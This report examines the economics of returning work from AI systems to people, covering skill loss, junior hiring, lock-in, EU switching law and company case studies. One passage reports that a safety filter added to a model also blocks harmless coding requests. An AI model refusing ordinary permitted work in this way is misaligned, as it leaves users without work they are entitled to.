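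An AI system that gives good personal advice makes studying less worthwhile. Cutting back is sensible for each person, but it reduces contributions to the shared stock of general knowledge. Studying then becomes even less rewarding, because its usefulness depends on that knowledge. If people's effort responds strongly enough to its rewards, the economy can have two long-run states, one with plentiful general knowledge and one with none. More accurate AI advice widens the range of starting points that lead to the state with none. Above a certain accuracy, only that state remains, and general knowledge collapses wherever the economy starts. Acemoglu and colleagues find that better ways of pooling what people learn make collapse less likely. As evidence that contributions can fall, they cite reduced activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, after ChatGPT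 appeared.

According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, reversing the collapse in this model would require a temporary moratorium on AI agents until public knowledge recovers past the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on their accuracy. Without the cap, sufficiently accurate AI would cause another collapse, much as people in the models of individual skill decay can slide back after a temporary ban ends.

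Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in each generation of this model are identical and that generations don't overlap. She argues that adding overlap would change the results about stability. Older people who still know the subject could slow a collapse, but Ide's model has overlapping generations and still loses knowledge when the best of the older generation take on fewer novices.

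### Are firms hiring fewer beginners?

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, use US payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million workers a month to track employment in five groups of occupations, ranked by exposure to AI. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% gap in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and there is no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

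The gap comes from hiring. Fewer young workers are getting jobs in exposed occupations, but those who have them are not leaving or losing them at a higher rate than others. If that continues, cohorts will be missing from these occupations, although a shortage of experts would take years to appear, as it did in the benefits office.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. When they control for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, the difference between the most and least exposed groups shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. They also find that some trends already differed before ChatGPT. In a national survey, they find a much smaller gap of about 2 points between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data.

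Remote work is the main rival to AI as an explanation for the fall in junior hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) analyze 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, UK, Canada and Australia. The occupations most exposed to generative AI are largely the ones people can do from home. High exposure to either AI or remote work, considered separately, predicts a fall of around 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who are junior. When they include both, the effect of remote work remains, but the effect of AI shrinks sharply and is often statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggest that juniors who work remotely are harder to supervise and learn more slowly.

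The relative decline in junior hiring began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out. This timing supports explanations based on remote work. The economist Joshua Mask also finds lower earnings for new workers in occupations exposed to remote work, but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, in research described in Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young* (2026).

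But Brynjolfsson and colleagues get a different answer from their payroll data. Controlling for remote work only reduces their 18-point difference to 15 points, and AI exposure still predicts a fall in the junior share of new hires when they follow Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they can. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler use online résumés and job advertisements and define "junior" by role instead of age. Remote work probably explains the start of the decline better than AI does, but it less readily explains why the gap is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks.

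How easily firms could start training juniors again depends partly on why they stopped. If remote work is the cause, Lambert and Schindler are fairly optimistic, because firms can learn to manage and teach juniors who work remotely. If AI is the cause, firms have less reason to hire juniors at all, and Lambert and Schindler think more drastic policies would be necessary.

Neither dataset shows whether Ide's mechanism is operating, because that depends on who trains the young people the leading firms turn away. Ide cites press reports of graduates joining smaller firms that used to struggle to attract them, and older research by Paul Oyer showing that economists who graduated in weak job markets started at lower-ranked institutions and published less for years afterward. In the payroll data, total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds has fallen by only about 2%, because growth in less exposed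 occupations has offset most of the decline in more exposed ones, so many of the young people missing from the exposed occupations may be learning a different job.

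## Equipment, data and procedures built around an AI system

An organization may have enough skilled people to take over from its AI system but lack the equipment or data they need to do the work. A warehouse may no longer have aisles wide enough to walk down, or a benefits office may keep its files in a form that only its AI system can use. Economists have studied this kind of commitment since the 1970s, mostly to explain why firms make some things themselves and buy others.

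### Assets with one good use

Asset specificity is how much value an asset loses when its owner uses it for anything other than its intended purpose. A conveyor that fits only one vendor's robots is much more specific than a delivery van. The economist Oliver Williamson used the idea to explain which work firms keep in-house. As Klotz (2026) summarizes it in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, specialized investments tie two parties together and expose the investor to hold-up, in which the other party demands better terms once the investor has spent the money.

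Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian worked out in 1978 that the other party can demand almost all of an asset's quasi-rent from its owner. The quasi-rent is the asset's value in its present use minus its value in the best alternative, and the owner would rather give up any smaller amount than walk away.

Suppose a retailer can design a new warehouse either for human workers or for robots directed by one vendor's AI system. (The figures are invented.) Both designs cost the same to build. After running costs, the warehouse would earn $9 million a year with people and $12 million with robots, so the retailer chooses robots. Converting the building for people later would cost $80 million, or $4 million a year at 5% interest, so switching to people would then be worth only $5 million a year. Switching the robots to a rival vendor's system would be worth $10 million a year, after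 the cost of the change.

The quasi-rent is therefore $2 million a year, and the vendor can raise its fee by that much before the retailer prefers the rival. Without a rival, the retailer's best alternative would be going back to people, and the vendor could take up to $7 million a year. That would leave the retailer with $5 million, $4 million less than if it had built for people from the start.

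Competition between vendors protects the retailer from hold-up, but it doesn't reduce the cost of bringing people back. Before construction, a $3 million drop in the yearly value of robots would have made people the better choice. After construction, the drop has to be $7 million, however many vendors there are. The extra $4 million is the yearly interest on the reversal cost, which lowers the reversal trigger in Dixit's model in the same way.

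In 1986, David Teece described co-specialized assets, each of which is worth much less without the other. One of his examples was Mazda's rotary engine, which needed specialized repair shops. Human work often depends on such pairs. If a hospital wants nurses to take over from an AI system that monitors patients, it needs both bedside displays and nurses who can interpret them, and paying for only one achieves almost nothing. In Banerjee and Singh's model, an organization can move a task back in small portions, each worthwhile on its own, but the hospital would have to convert at least a whole ward at a time.

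### What an organization would have to undo

Data is cheap to restore if the organization has kept records that people can read. Restoring it becomes more expensive as more of the useful information is stored in forms that suit one AI system, such as prompts and agent memories. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, note that applications built around one model's quirks may be costly to "transplant" elsewhere. Another AI system might be able to use some of this material after conversion, but caseworkers would need the original documents and a screen to read them on.

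Workflows are easiest to restore where AI took over one step and the organization left the surrounding steps unchanged. If a benefits office has merged reading, deciding and writing to the claimant into one automated step, then to go back it has to design separate jobs again and decide who checks whose work. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (Schieferdecker, 2026) describes how organizations that produce software with AI may fit their processes, tests, knowledge bases and skills to one platform.

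Schieferdecker points out that AI agents can produce code faster than people can check it, and that some of the agents' plans and drafts are short-lived. A team that takes back a program after agents have rewritten it for two years has to learn code that none of its members wrote, possibly without any record of why it works as it does. This part of the reversal cost grows with the amount of work AI has done, even if the engineers have stayed in practice.

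The cost of undoing physical changes depends more on timing. If the retailer had kept walkways and hand controls in its warehouse, people could return fairly quickly. Without them, it faces the $80 million conversion. But racks and conveyors wear out, and when the retailer has to replace them anyway, a layout for people costs no more than another one for robots, so it avoids most of the $80 million. Similarly, a fixed-term contract with a penalty for leaving early costs nothing to leave on the day it expires. Human skill has no comparable date when it becomes easier to restore, and staff may forget more while an organization waits for its equipment to wear out or its contract to end.

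Laws can also set deadlines based on how fast an AI system works. Suppose AI lets the benefits office decide claims on the day they arrive, and the legislature then makes same-day decisions a legal requirement. The office receives 400 claims on an average working day and 600 on the busiest. When caseworkers had two months to decide, they could spread out the peaks, so the office needed only enough staff for 400 claims a day. To meet the same-day deadline with caseworkers, it would need enough staff for 600, which would raise the cost of human work from $56 a claim to about $84. This is mostly a running cost, so the office would prefer an AI system at $58 a claim even if reversal were free. The office can't repeal the deadline itself, though the legislature could do so at little expense.

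Insurance could also make it harder to return work from AI to people. According to Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, ElevenLabs launched an insured AI voice agent in February 2026, after a certification process that included simulated attacks. They expect the best-placed insurers to be those with detailed, real-time records of AI agents' actions. Insurers that rely on these records might charge more to cover staff who don't produce them, though this is speculation. Liability is less of an obstacle, at least for software that a firm builds with AI. Klotz notes that vendors of AI coding tools disclaim responsibility for the code, so the firm already bears the consequences of errors and would still bear them if people wrote it.

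### A buyer that can't threaten to leave

In the models discussed so far, a high reversal cost matters because the organization might later want to go back. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, give a reason switching costs can do harm even if nobody ever leaves.

Their model has a vendor that supplies an AI system and a buyer that uses it. The vendor first chooses t, how open the system is to inspection, and e, how much it does to prevent harm. The buyer then chooses m, how closely to monitor the system. Harm occurs with probability θ − e. Usable evidence of it turns up with probability

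p = 1 − exp(−αt − βm)

where α and β measure how much openness and monitoring help. With evidence, the buyer can recover part of its loss, for example by demanding compensation and threatening to leave. The recoverable share is δ if switching is free and δ/(1 + s) if the switching cost is s. At s = 9, the buyer has only a tenth of the bargaining power it would have with free switching.

Monitoring pays only if the buyer can act on what it finds. The buyer therefore increases m until

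k·m = κ(θ − e) × δ/(1 + s) × β·exp(−αt − βm)

where the left side is the cost of slightly more monitoring and the right side is the extra loss the buyer can expect to recover. κ is the size of the loss, and k sets the cost of monitoring. When s rises, the right side shrinks and the buyer monitors less.

A regulator can penalize the vendor only if there is evidence, so a vendor that expects weaker monitoring also expects lower penalties and has less reason to prevent harm. It makes the system only as open to inspection as buyers require, because with any less it would lose the sale. Burnat and Davidson call this proxy compliance, meaning that the vendor meets the visible standard but does less to prevent harm than would be best for society.

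The table uses the settings of their worked example, in which the chance of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing and the best outcome for society is no harm. The middle two rows are their results, and the first and last come from solving the same equations for this report.

| Switching cost s | Monitoring m | Prevention e | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
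| 9 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Too high ever to leave | 0 | 0.18 | 0.42 |

Cutting the switching cost from 9 to 1 reduces the chance of harm by about 27%. Even if switching is free, the chance of harm is still 0.21, because monitoring is still costly for the buyer and the regulator still needs evidence. A strong enough system of independent audits would lead the vendor to prevent all harm at any switching cost, but Burnat and Davidson warn that real audits can become a formality that would achieve little.

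In the model, s is the cost of changing providers, but the algebra would be the same if the buyer threatened to give the work back to people. That threat might be more useful when every vendor's system has the same fault. The model also implies that a locked-in buyer learns less about how its AI system performs, so an office with a high reversal cost could also miss the evidence that it should return the work to people.

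The numbers are illustrative, and the model probably understates what easy switching could achieve. It covers a single sale by one vendor, whose benefit is fixed once the buyer adopts the system. The vendor's choices therefore depend on possible penalties but not on the risk of losing the customer to a competitor, which might be the stronger pressure in a real market.

### European law on leaving a cloud provider

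Burnat and Davidson's remedy for high switching costs is portability, the ability to take data and tools elsewhere. In the European Union this is partly a legal right. The Data Act, which has applied since September 12, 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor or to their own machines. According to Mondaq's *The EU Data Act's Switching Framework*, a provider can demand at most two months' notice, and the move should then take no more than 30 days. The customer has at least another 30 days to retrieve its data before the provider erases it.

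The Act also phases out switching charges, including fees for transferring data out. They end on January 12, 2027, although Article 34 still allows some charges, as Stevens (2026) notes in *What the Data Act Actually Changes on 12 January 2027*.

It is less clear which AI services these rules cover. According to Mondaq, they are easy to apply to rented servers and storage but much harder to apply to complex business software, which customers buy for what it does rather than for access to computing power. A system that decides benefit claims could well be one of these harder cases.

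The rules may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed exemptions for contracts signed by September 12, 2025, if the service is largely customized or the provider is fairly small. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026), a June 2026 compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, would also let providers include proportionate early-termination penalties in fixed-term contracts. Draft opinions from two European Parliament committees would delete the exemptions, partly because providers might relabel standard services as custom-made. The exempt contracts would still be subject to the limits on switching charges, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*.

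None of this is law yet. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on October 21, 2026, but industry groups cited by Simmons & Simmons don't expect Parliament to settle its own before early 2027. If the final law still allows early-termination penalties, a customer that can move its data for free could still pay a lot to end its contract.

If a benefits office wanted to go back to using caseworkers, the Data Act would help with the contract and the files. The notice period and the move should take about three months in total, but a new caseworker in the earlier example needed five years of training.

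### Can AI agents make it cheap to leave?

Catalini and colleagues argue that AI agents will do what the law is meant to do by driving the cost of switching "toward zero". They are writing about systems of record, the software that holds an organization's accounts, payroll or customer data. Customers stay with an old system because leaving means transferring years of data, resetting payments, keeping up with legal requirements and notifying everyone affected. An agent could do these tasks because they have clear tests of success, such as whether a payment went through. It would run the old and new systems side by side until the new one was stable.

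They allow for exceptions when a vendor holds a history of interactions that the customer can't export, when business partners refuse to move, or when a mistake would be too serious to risk. For example, they expect agents to make it mechanically easier to change payroll providers, but think the old provider would keep some advantage from its record of handling tax filings and correcting errors.

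Klotz gives reasons to expect more exceptions than that. Current coding agents do well on clearly specified, fairly self-contained tasks. They do much worse at moving old systems with undocumented connections and unwritten business rules, which are often the ones organizations find hardest to leave. Vendors can use AI too, and Klotz expects their personalized features and built-in assistants to create new switching costs.

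Organizations might also replace one dependency with another. Schieferdecker warns that a firm that uses AI to write its own software can become tied to a particular AI model and its tools. Klotz thinks this would tie firms down less than a traditional software vendor does, because the firm owns its code and several companies offer comparable models. All three works rely on theory here and do not measure what organizations paid to switch before and after agents arrived. Data transfer seems likely to become cheaper, but a switching cost near zero is still a forecast.

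The forecast, even if right, concerns only moves from one software system to another. Most such moves are changes of supplier, and making them easier could encourage delegation. A firm that can replace its AI model at little cost benefits more from progress in AI, which in Tewari's model favors deploying early.

Agents could also make some parts of a return to human work cheaper, by building the screens and forms that caseworkers need and drafting manuals from records of past decisions. Catalini and colleagues think firms will collect especially useful records, such as an expert's corrections to a draft or an engineer's reasons for blocking a release. Firms would collect these mainly to improve and check their AI systems, but trainees could learn from them too.

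Catalini and colleagues also propose "synthetic practice", in which people learn by working through simulated cases, and expect it to shorten the time it takes to master a job. The simulations would have to include unfamiliar cases, which Casner and colleagues suspect are missing from pilots' regular training.

Unwritten rules are lost when the staff who know them leave. An agent could later describe how the AI system had decided claims, but it would have little evidence of how caseworkers used to handle the difficult ones. The office would do better to have agents interview its caseworkers before they leave. Documentation would not remove other obstacles to reversing the delegation, such as narrow warehouse aisles or deadlines set by law.

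The benefits office example illustrates how much difference agents could make. Suppose its $3 million reversal cost consists of $1.8 million for recruiting and training, $700,000 for procedures and screens, and $500,000 for leaving the contract. If agents cut the first item by a third and the second by 80% but can't affect the third, the reversal cost falls to $1.84 million. Suppose they also reduce the cost of setting up the AI system from $4 million to $1 million. The table shows the triggers from Dixit's model with the same settings as before and an AI system that costs $40 a claim to run.

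| | Delegates when AI's value per claim rises above | Goes back when it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | $51.60 | $31.70 |
| Cheaper set-up only | $48.90 | $32.70 |
| Cheaper set-up and cheaper reversal | $47.90 | $33.50 |

In the second row, a cheaper set-up leads the office to go back sooner even though the reversal cost hasn't changed, because returning to AI later would cost less. With both costs lower, the office goes back once it is losing about $6.50 a claim, compared with $8.30 originally. The two one-off costs together fall by nearly 60%, but the range of inaction narrows by only 28%.

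## Organizations that took work back from AI or lost access to it

The benefits office's $3 million reversal cost is made up, and real figures are scarce. A few companies have brought people back after giving work to AI, but they have said little about what it cost, and most still had many of the people they needed. Other organizations have lost access to an AI model, but they could replace it with another.

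### Klarna hired people and kept its AI

The best-known case is Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay for purchases later. In early 2024 it launched a customer service assistant that uses OpenAI's technology. According to OpenAI, the assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did the work of 700 full-time agents. Sebastian Siemiatkowski, Klarna's chief executive, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the company's need for agents had fallen from about 3,000 to a little over 2,000. All of them worked for outside suppliers, which Klarna now expected to pay $40 million less than it had budgeted.

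By May 2025, Siemiatkowski thought Klarna had given too much weight to cost and had ended up with "lower quality". He wanted customers to always be able to talk to a person. According to The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), Klarna was running a two-agent pilot of remote jobs that people could log in to much as Uber drivers do. It hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and enthusiastic customers.

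Klarna eventually wanted to replace the few thousand agents who worked for its suppliers with its own. heise online's *After AI offensive* points out that this is insourcing and takes no work away from AI. Siemiatkowski told Big Technology that the headlines about a retreat from AI were wrong. The assistant still handled two-thirds of chats, and he estimated that it did the work of about 800 people. Customer Experience Dive reported that he had raised the figure to 853 by November 2025.

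It isn't clear how much quality had suffered. Klarna reported no drop in customer satisfaction after it launched the assistant, while Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that customers complained of generic answers to complicated questions. Both could be right, because most questions are simple and average satisfaction can stay high even when service on the hard ones is poor.

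The cost of the extra human service is hard to find in Klarna's accounts. Spending on customer service and operations rose 19%, from $42 million in the third quarter of 2024 to $50 million a year later, but the number of active users rose 32%, so spending per user fell by about 10%. Fisher (2025), in *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service*, relays a Business Insider report that Klarna also moved employees from marketing, engineering, legal and other teams into customer service, though nobody outside the company knows how many. This saves on recruitment, but Klarna loses the work they would otherwise have done.

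Siemiatkowski still expects Klarna's own workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. Klarna has therefore expanded the role of human service without reversing its delegation to AI.

### Commonwealth Bank changed its mind before the staff had left

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced it no longer needed 45 customer service employees because an AI "voice bot" was handling calls. The bank claimed the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*. Employees said calls were increasing, and that managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer the phones. Their union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

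The bank reversed its decision in August. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the roles were not redundant. According to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, management admitted it had not properly considered that the rise in calls would continue for months. The 45 employees could stay in their jobs, move to another job in the bank, or leave with a redundancy payment.

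The bank acted early enough to offer people the jobs they already had, though some reports describe this as rehiring. It did not have to recruit or retrain anyone, and the 45 were under 2% of its roughly 2,400 contact center staff. Any cost came from the overtime, the dispute and the payments to those who still chose to leave. The bank withdrew only some of the job cuts and may have kept the bot. Campbell (2025), in *CBA backs down on AI-induced job cuts*, puts the total number of cuts announced at 90.

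The case is more useful as evidence about who can order work returned to people. The phone staff noticed the problem before management accepted it, and they could press the point through a union and a tribunal. Customers of an office with no human staff would have had no call figures and no one inside to report them.

### Ford looked for experienced engineers

In June 2026 the carmaker Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over the previous three years because AI tools for quality control had not worked as well as it expected. Some had worked for Ford before and others for its suppliers, according to IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire*. Ford has not said that it dismissed all the engineers because of AI.

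*ИИ-бумеранг* (2026), a round-up of such cases in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, instead dates the engineers' return to 2026. It connects the return with Ford's warranty repairs, which cost $4.8 billion in 2023. That figure can't be used as the cost of delegating to AI, because cars need repairs for many reasons and some of the faults probably came from older designs. Vedomosti also reports that Ford added 100,000 automated tests and rose from tenth place to third in a survey of new-car quality. If the tests and the engineers' return both helped, the return explains only part of the improvement.

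If the three-year timing is right, Ford added about 117 of these engineers a year. It may have spread out the hiring because it was in no hurry, or because experienced engineers were hard to find all at once. Ford could at least look for them at its suppliers, where some had stayed in practice.

IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire* says IBM found that hiring fewer beginners leads to a shortage of experienced staff several years later, and that the company is now recruiting more young people. The article gives no figures, and generative AI is so recent that IBM may have been forecasting this shortage rather than observing it. If so, IBM acted on the problem of the benefits office's missing cohort before it ran out of experienced staff.

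### Surveys of rehiring

The staffing firm Robert Half asked 2,000 US hiring managers whether their organization had cut a role mainly because of productivity gains from AI or automation and later rehired for that exact role. IBTimes UK reports that 32% said it had. Of these, 40% mentioned organizational knowledge that AI could not replace, 38% had needed more human oversight than expected, and 35% had gained less productivity than expected.

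Careerminds, which helps laid-off employees find new jobs, got a much higher figure from 600 human resources leaders. IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned* reports that 33% said their company had rehired for between a quarter and half of the roles it had cut, and 36% said more than half. The two results are compatible because Careerminds surveyed only people involved in AI-related layoffs, while Robert Half surveyed hiring managers in general. Both firms have a commercial interest in the subject.

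These figures suggest that companies often return work to people, at least soon after a layoff, but they don't show that doing so is cheap. A manager who rehired just one employee could answer yes to Robert Half's question. The surveys also don't report how long AI had been doing the work or what share of it went back to people. For example, a company that cut ten support agents and rehired six might have given the six a different job and left most of the support work with AI.

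AzerNEWS's *Companies begin rehiring workers laid off due to AI*, relaying the Associated Press, reports that some returning employees want more money than before. They cite the extra work of checking AI's answers and correcting its mistakes. An organization would keep paying these higher wages after it finished recruiting.

### Losing access to a model

Unlike companies that choose when to bring people back, customers may lose access to an AI model without warning. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users. It restored access on July 1, 19 days after the suspension began.

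The suspension of Fable 5 was a weak test of whether organizations could return work to people. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes a company statement that Anthropic's other models stayed available. Customers also had only three days to build anything around the new model before losing access. Most could presumably return to whatever they had used the week before without changing suppliers.

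Those who waited for Fable 5 got a slightly different product. To satisfy the government, Anthropic had added a filter against a technique for getting around the model's safeguards. The filter also stops harmless requests more often during routine coding. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. A business that had tested the original version would have had to repeat some of its tests, even though the supplier and model name had not changed.

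Cursor, a tool for writing software with AI, had far more notice. SpaceX acquired it in 2026, and on August 28 OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor with its models. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives a proposed end date of November 12, 76 days later, which was the longest notice the contract allowed. OpenAI and Cursor had worked together for nearly four years. OpenAI said it couldn't be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken contracts.

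Programmers who use Cursor do not have to write code by hand, because they can choose another company's model. According to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), they can also keep using supported OpenAI models in Cursor by connecting their own OpenAI accounts. The announcement therefore forces Cursor to change suppliers, but for some programmers it changes only which company bills them.

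An organization has to return work to people only if no suitable model is available or a rule bars AI from the task. If a court decided that only a person may refuse a disability claim, for example, the benefits office could not comply by switching vendors. The Fable 5 order applied only to particular models and OpenAI's decision only to a particular customer, so neither made a return to people necessary.

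### Whether people will work without AI

Even if an organization has enough skilled staff to take work back from AI, the staff may not want it back. The best evidence is a by-product of an experiment by METR (2026), an organization that tests AI systems, on how much AI speeds up experienced programmers. Starting in August 2025, METR recruited 57 programmers and paid them $50 an hour to work on their own open-source projects. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI.

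METR had growing difficulty recruiting and keeping programmers for its study because more of them refused to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those it surveyed said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Another completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI.

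The experiment was missing the tasks on which programmers expected AI to help most, so it probably underestimated the difference AI makes. Tasks took 18% less time with AI among programmers who had also taken part in METR's earlier study, and 4% less among new recruits, but both estimates are compatible with no effect. This means that working without AI took the first group about 22% longer and the second about 4% longer. An organization that tested a return to working without AI, using volunteers and tasks of their choice, would probably underestimate the slowdown for the same reason.

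METR thinks the reluctance affects only a minority of programmers and tasks. It also cut hourly pay from $150 to $50 between the two studies, which probably made people less willing to take part, although METR attributes most of the change to higher expectations of AI. These programmers had a median of ten years' experience and could presumably still do the work without AI. They were also free to refuse. An employer could order its staff to work without AI, but some might leave for a competitor that allowed it.

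If higher pay can overcome this reluctance, the extra pay becomes part of the cost of human work. After the court ruling in the earlier example, caseworkers cost the benefits office $56 a claim and AI cost $58. If the extra pay caseworkers wanted for working without AI added 4% to the cost of a claim, they would cost $58.24. The office would then keep its AI system even if reversal were free.

### Why the known cases may be the cheap ones

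The cases differ in how long AI had been doing the work and in who or what could replace it.

| Case | Time before the return or cut-off | Available replacement | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Over a year | Outsourced agents and staff from other teams | More human service, with AI still handling two-thirds of chats |
| Commonwealth Bank | Weeks after it announced the cuts | The same 45 employees | The bank cancelled the job cuts |
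| Ford | Unclear | Former employees and suppliers' engineers | Engineers worked alongside AI tools |
| Fable 5 | Three days | Other AI models | Customers lost one model for 19 days |
| Cursor | Nearly four years | Other AI models, or direct accounts with OpenAI | OpenAI announced an end to its supply |

Klarna and Commonwealth Bank also had little to rebuild. Both had kept people answering customers throughout, so they still had the procedures, software and managers. They could add human agents a few at a time, unlike the hospital in the earlier example, which would have to convert a whole ward. Customer service also draws on a large labor market, and Klarna thought it could recruit students. Ford needed people with years of experience, which makes its case more relevant to skilled work, but its dates are the vaguest of the three. None of the three companies gave up AI altogether.

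These cases are also a biased sample. Organizations usually take work back because AI is doing it badly, and they often discover this early, while people still remember the job. Such failures are common. In an IBM survey cited by Fortune (2025), only about one in four AI projects delivered the promised return. Successful projects continue for years, so nobody learns what it would cost to end them.

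The cost of early reversals could be a misleading guide to the cost of later ones. Suppose 100 organizations delegate the same work to AI, and reversal costs $1 million after one year and $1 million more each year after that. In 40 of them, AI fails in the first year, and they return the work to people for $1 million each. These are the only known reversals until year ten, when a new law requires people to do the work and the other 60, which had been satisfied with AI, have to pay $10 million each.

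High reversal costs also keep some failures out of the record. Suppose two firms each pay $300,000 a year more for AI than they would for human workers, and each will switch back only if the savings repay the one-off cost within five years. A firm with a reversal cost of $1 million switches back, while one with a cost of $10 million keeps its AI system, so a survey of rehiring would count only the first firm.

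Cut-offs imposed from outside could correct for this, because they affect successful systems as well as failing ones. The Fable 5 suspension and OpenAI's decision about Cursor were both imposed from outside, but the customers could switch to other models.

Ingka Group, the largest operator of IKEA stores, has had no obvious reason to take work back from AI. It introduced a customer service chatbot called Billie in 2021, and by 2023 the chatbot was handling about 47% of enquiries. PYMNTS's *IKEA Turned 8,500 Call Agents Into Design Consultants* (2026) describes how Ingka retrained about 8,500 call center employees to help customers design their homes remotely. Those still with the company could probably relearn the old job quickly. But they now bring in sales, so moving them back to the phones could cost Ingka far more in lost revenue than in training.

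## Why a firm may be able to return when a society cannot

Klarna, Commonwealth Bank and Ford all went back to human workers while many other employers still had people doing the same kind of work. A company that tried this after its whole industry had delegated that work to AI would probably pay more, even if its own history with AI was the same.

Imagine an insurer that wants people to decide its claims again. If its rivals still use AI, it will lose customers when it raises premiums to pay the new staff. If the rivals have also stopped training claims handlers, the insurer will find few to hire. The companies that used to sell case-handling screens and training courses may have closed for lack of customers, in which case the insurer would have to build its own.

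Common standards can make it harder to return. If most insurers accept claims only in a format made for AI systems, garages and hospitals will send every claim that way. *Coordination and Lock-In* (Farrell and Klemperer, 2007) distinguishes such network effects, which can lock in a whole market, from the switching costs that tie one customer to one vendor. An insurer can get out of its own contract, but it can't change the format by itself. Kulveit and colleagues expect something similar in culture, where people may eventually be unable to take part in some activities without AI, much as they need lawyers to deal with the legal system.

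### Returning alone and returning together

Suppose AI turns out to cost each insurer that uses it $5 million a year in bad decisions. Let x be the share of insurers that have delegated. An insurer that goes back to people avoids the $5 million but loses 4x a year to rivals that still use AI. It also pays a one-off reversal cost of 10 + 20x, where 20x is a scarcity term for people and services that are harder to find once other insurers have stopped using them. (The figures are invented and in millions of dollars.) At 10% interest, the yearly cost of returning alone is

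4x + 0.1 × (10 + 20x) = 1 + 6x.

An insurer that returns alone saves more than it loses only if x, the share of insurers that have delegated, is below two thirds. The saving is 5 a year. When 90% have delegated, returning alone costs 6.4 a year, so each insurer keeps an AI system that it would rather not have. If all the insurers that had delegated returned together, none would lose business to rivals using AI. Each would save 5 a year and pay only the interest on its one-off cost, which is 2.8 a year.

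The table also shows what happens if skilled people are much harder to find and the scarcity term is 60x.

| Share delegated | Alone, 20x | Together, 20x | Alone, 60x | Together, 60x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 0.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 7.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 6.4 |

With the higher scarcity term, an insurer returns alone only if x is below 0.4, while a joint return is worthwhile as long as x is below two thirds. When x is 0.9, a joint return costs 6.4 a year and saves 5, so insurers would stay with AI even if they could coordinate perfectly.

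The formula probably understates the cost of a joint return, because it assigns an insurer the same one-off cost whether it recruits alone or at the same time as everyone else. Suppose 90 out of 100 insurers have delegated their claims handling, and each would need 100 handlers to return. If 2,000 former handlers can still do the job, one insurer returning alone could fill all its posts quickly. If all 90 returned at once, they would need 9,000 handlers, and 7,000 posts would stay empty until new people had trained.

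### When the harm falls on other people

Now suppose the $5 million is a loss to claimants whom the AI system wrongly refuses, and the insurers never have to compensate them. An insurer that returned would save nothing and pay 1 + 6x, or at least $1 million a year, so no insurer returns at any x. The insurers would not want a joint return either, although at x = 0.9 and with the original scarcity term it would cost each insurer $2.8 million a year and spare its claimants $5 million.

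Making insurers liable for the whole loss would only put them back in the original example. At x = 0.9, an insurer would pay claimants $5 million a year and still keep the AI system, because returning alone would cost $6.4 million. Full liability could still give insurers a reason to prevent harm. Burnat and Davidson find that liability tied to outcomes does this for an AI vendor, even where regulators have trouble detecting the harm.

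### Whether an agreement would hold

If the insurers bear the harm themselves, they should be able to keep an agreement to return. An insurer that expects the others to go back would pay 2.8 to save 5. Once back, it has no reason to delegate again, because it can lose at most 4 a year to rivals using AI. Economists call this a coordination problem, since each insurer wants to return as long as it is confident that the others will.

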